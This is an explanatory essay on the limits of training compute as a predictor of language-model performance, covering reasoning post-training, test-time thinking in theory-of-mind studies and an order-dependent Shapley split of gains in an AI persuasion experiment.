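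### Why training compute leaves more out than it used to

The formula C ≈ 6ND covers only pretraining, which hardly mattered until recently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers gained better methods for using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

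Its example starts with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the newer methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform equally well. Total training cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. On a chart of scores against training compute, the newer model would have the same score as the older one at about a ninth of the compute. A line through the two would be flat, although more compute might still improve either model.

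Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Doing the same at GPT-4.5's scale would have needed more time, experiments and data than OpenAI had. The figures are uncertain, and the tenfold saving varies between benchmarks. The article's examples of GPT-5's gains are coding and search, so the saving on social tasks could be quite different.

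The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would return to the older pattern and need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. The forecast rests partly on the rapid growth of post-training, which could soon make up a large share of training compute. A figure for pretraining alone would then leave out much of the compute a developer uses.

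Training compute, even when fully counted, doesn't include the computation a model uses to answer. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer uses roughly 26 times as much computation as it would for the answer alone, but its training compute stays the same. Two test results for one model can therefore differ because of a reasoning setting that a chart of scores against training compute doesn't show.

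### Thinking on and off

Turning thinking on and off in one model isolates the effect of thinking time, because the parameters stay the same. It doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both settings. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same series measures only the combined effect of thinking time and reasoning training.

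de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested Claude with thinking on and off. On standard false-belief stories, including ones about what one character thinks another believes, it got full marks either way. On stories involving lies, jokes and sarcasm, the two settings were about equal. On a test with several layers of belief, such as what Ama thought Matthias believed about Hannah, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

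The gap was larger on 14 new questions modelled on Tomer Ullman's altered stories. Claude's average works out at 71% with thinking and 50% without. It got full marks with thinking and half marks without on six questions, and its scores were the same on the other eight. The questions come in pairs that use the same kind of alteration, so the six differences are not six independent pieces of evidence.

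One of the half marks shows what thinking may add. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking time, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, its reply mentioned that Jake had packed the box and corrected the answer. Because the model could evidently work out the answer, de Haan and colleagues interpret the gain from thinking as greater robustness in finding a solution rather than a new form of reasoning about minds. Their follow-up question also gave the model more tokens to work with, which amounted to a little thinking time.

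Thinking didn't help on four questions, where Claude scored zero with or without it. In one of them, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it while he is away. In its reasoning, Claude treated this as a classic false-belief task and wrongly predicted that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers argue that the right answer requires picturing the scene, presumably because Adu would see the flower when he came back.

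de Haan and colleagues also reviewed published benchmark results. Reasoning models generally did better than ordinary ones, though GPT-4o sometimes matched them. The lead was most noticeable on FANToM, a benchmark about conversations that gives credit only if a model answers every question of one type about a story correctly. Such scoring exaggerates small gains in consistency, as it did in Kosinski's tasks.

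Other tests are less favourable to reasoning models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models from the same series on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. The reasoning models scored higher on ToMBench, but lower in every pairing on ToMATO and in most pairings on HiToM. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that reasoning versions did worse on some false-belief passages. Outside social tasks, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that switching on thinking sometimes lowered a Qwen model's scores on tasks about individual letters and symbols in a text.

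Thinking may also determine whether more capable models do better at all. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether models can act on what they and others know, not just answer questions about a story. On the part of the test that requires a model to keep track of its own knowledge, models without thinking did little better than chance, and the more capable ones did no better than the rest. Among thinking models, scores rose with general ability, and several recent models reached the human level. Thinking helped especially when the right move was to withhold information.

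### Splitting one gain three ways

In the second persuasion experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested all eight combinations of size, post-training and computation at answer time, so a real gain can be divided among the three. Post-training here means the extra training on persuasive conversations. Choosing among 12 replies stands in for thinking time, though it is a cruder use of computation than written reasoning.

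| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversational training only | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| With persuasion training | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| With the best of 12 replies | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| With both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

The effect rises by 4.00 points from the weakest combination to the strongest. We can divide this gain among the three changes by making them one at a time, in any of six orders, and recording what each adds.

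| Order of the changes | Size | Persuasion training | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, training, best of 12 | 1.71 | 0.17 | 2.12 |
| Size, best of 12, training | 1.71 | 0.17 | 2.12 |
| Training, size, best of 12 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 2.12 |
| Training, best of 12, size | 0.86 | 0.79 | 2.35 |
| Best of 12, size, training | 0.79 | 0.17 | 3.04 |
| Best of 12, training, size | 0.86 | 0.10 | 3.04 |
| Average of the six orders | 1.17 | 0.37 | 2.46 |

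Every row adds up to 4.00, but size accounts for 43% of the gain if it comes first and only 20% if it comes straight after the choice among replies. The choice among replies accounts for 53% to 76%. These shares depend on the order because the changes partly substitute for each other. One plausible reason is that a larger model writes fewer weak replies, so there is less to gain from filtering them out.

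Some or all of this interaction may be chance. Without persuasion training, choosing among replies added 0.92 points more to the small model than to the large one, and the sample sizes imply a standard error of roughly 0.7 for that difference. Order would still matter unless the true interactions were all zero.

The average in the last row is the Shapley value. It weights all orders equally, which is reasonable when nothing favours one of them, but it doesn't predict the result of any particular change. Choosing among 12 replies should add about 3 points for someone who already runs the small model and about 2 for someone who runs the large one.

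A developer can fill in all eight cells by testing its own models. When it replaces a commercial model with one that is larger, differently trained and slower to answer, outsiders usually see results for only the first and last cells.
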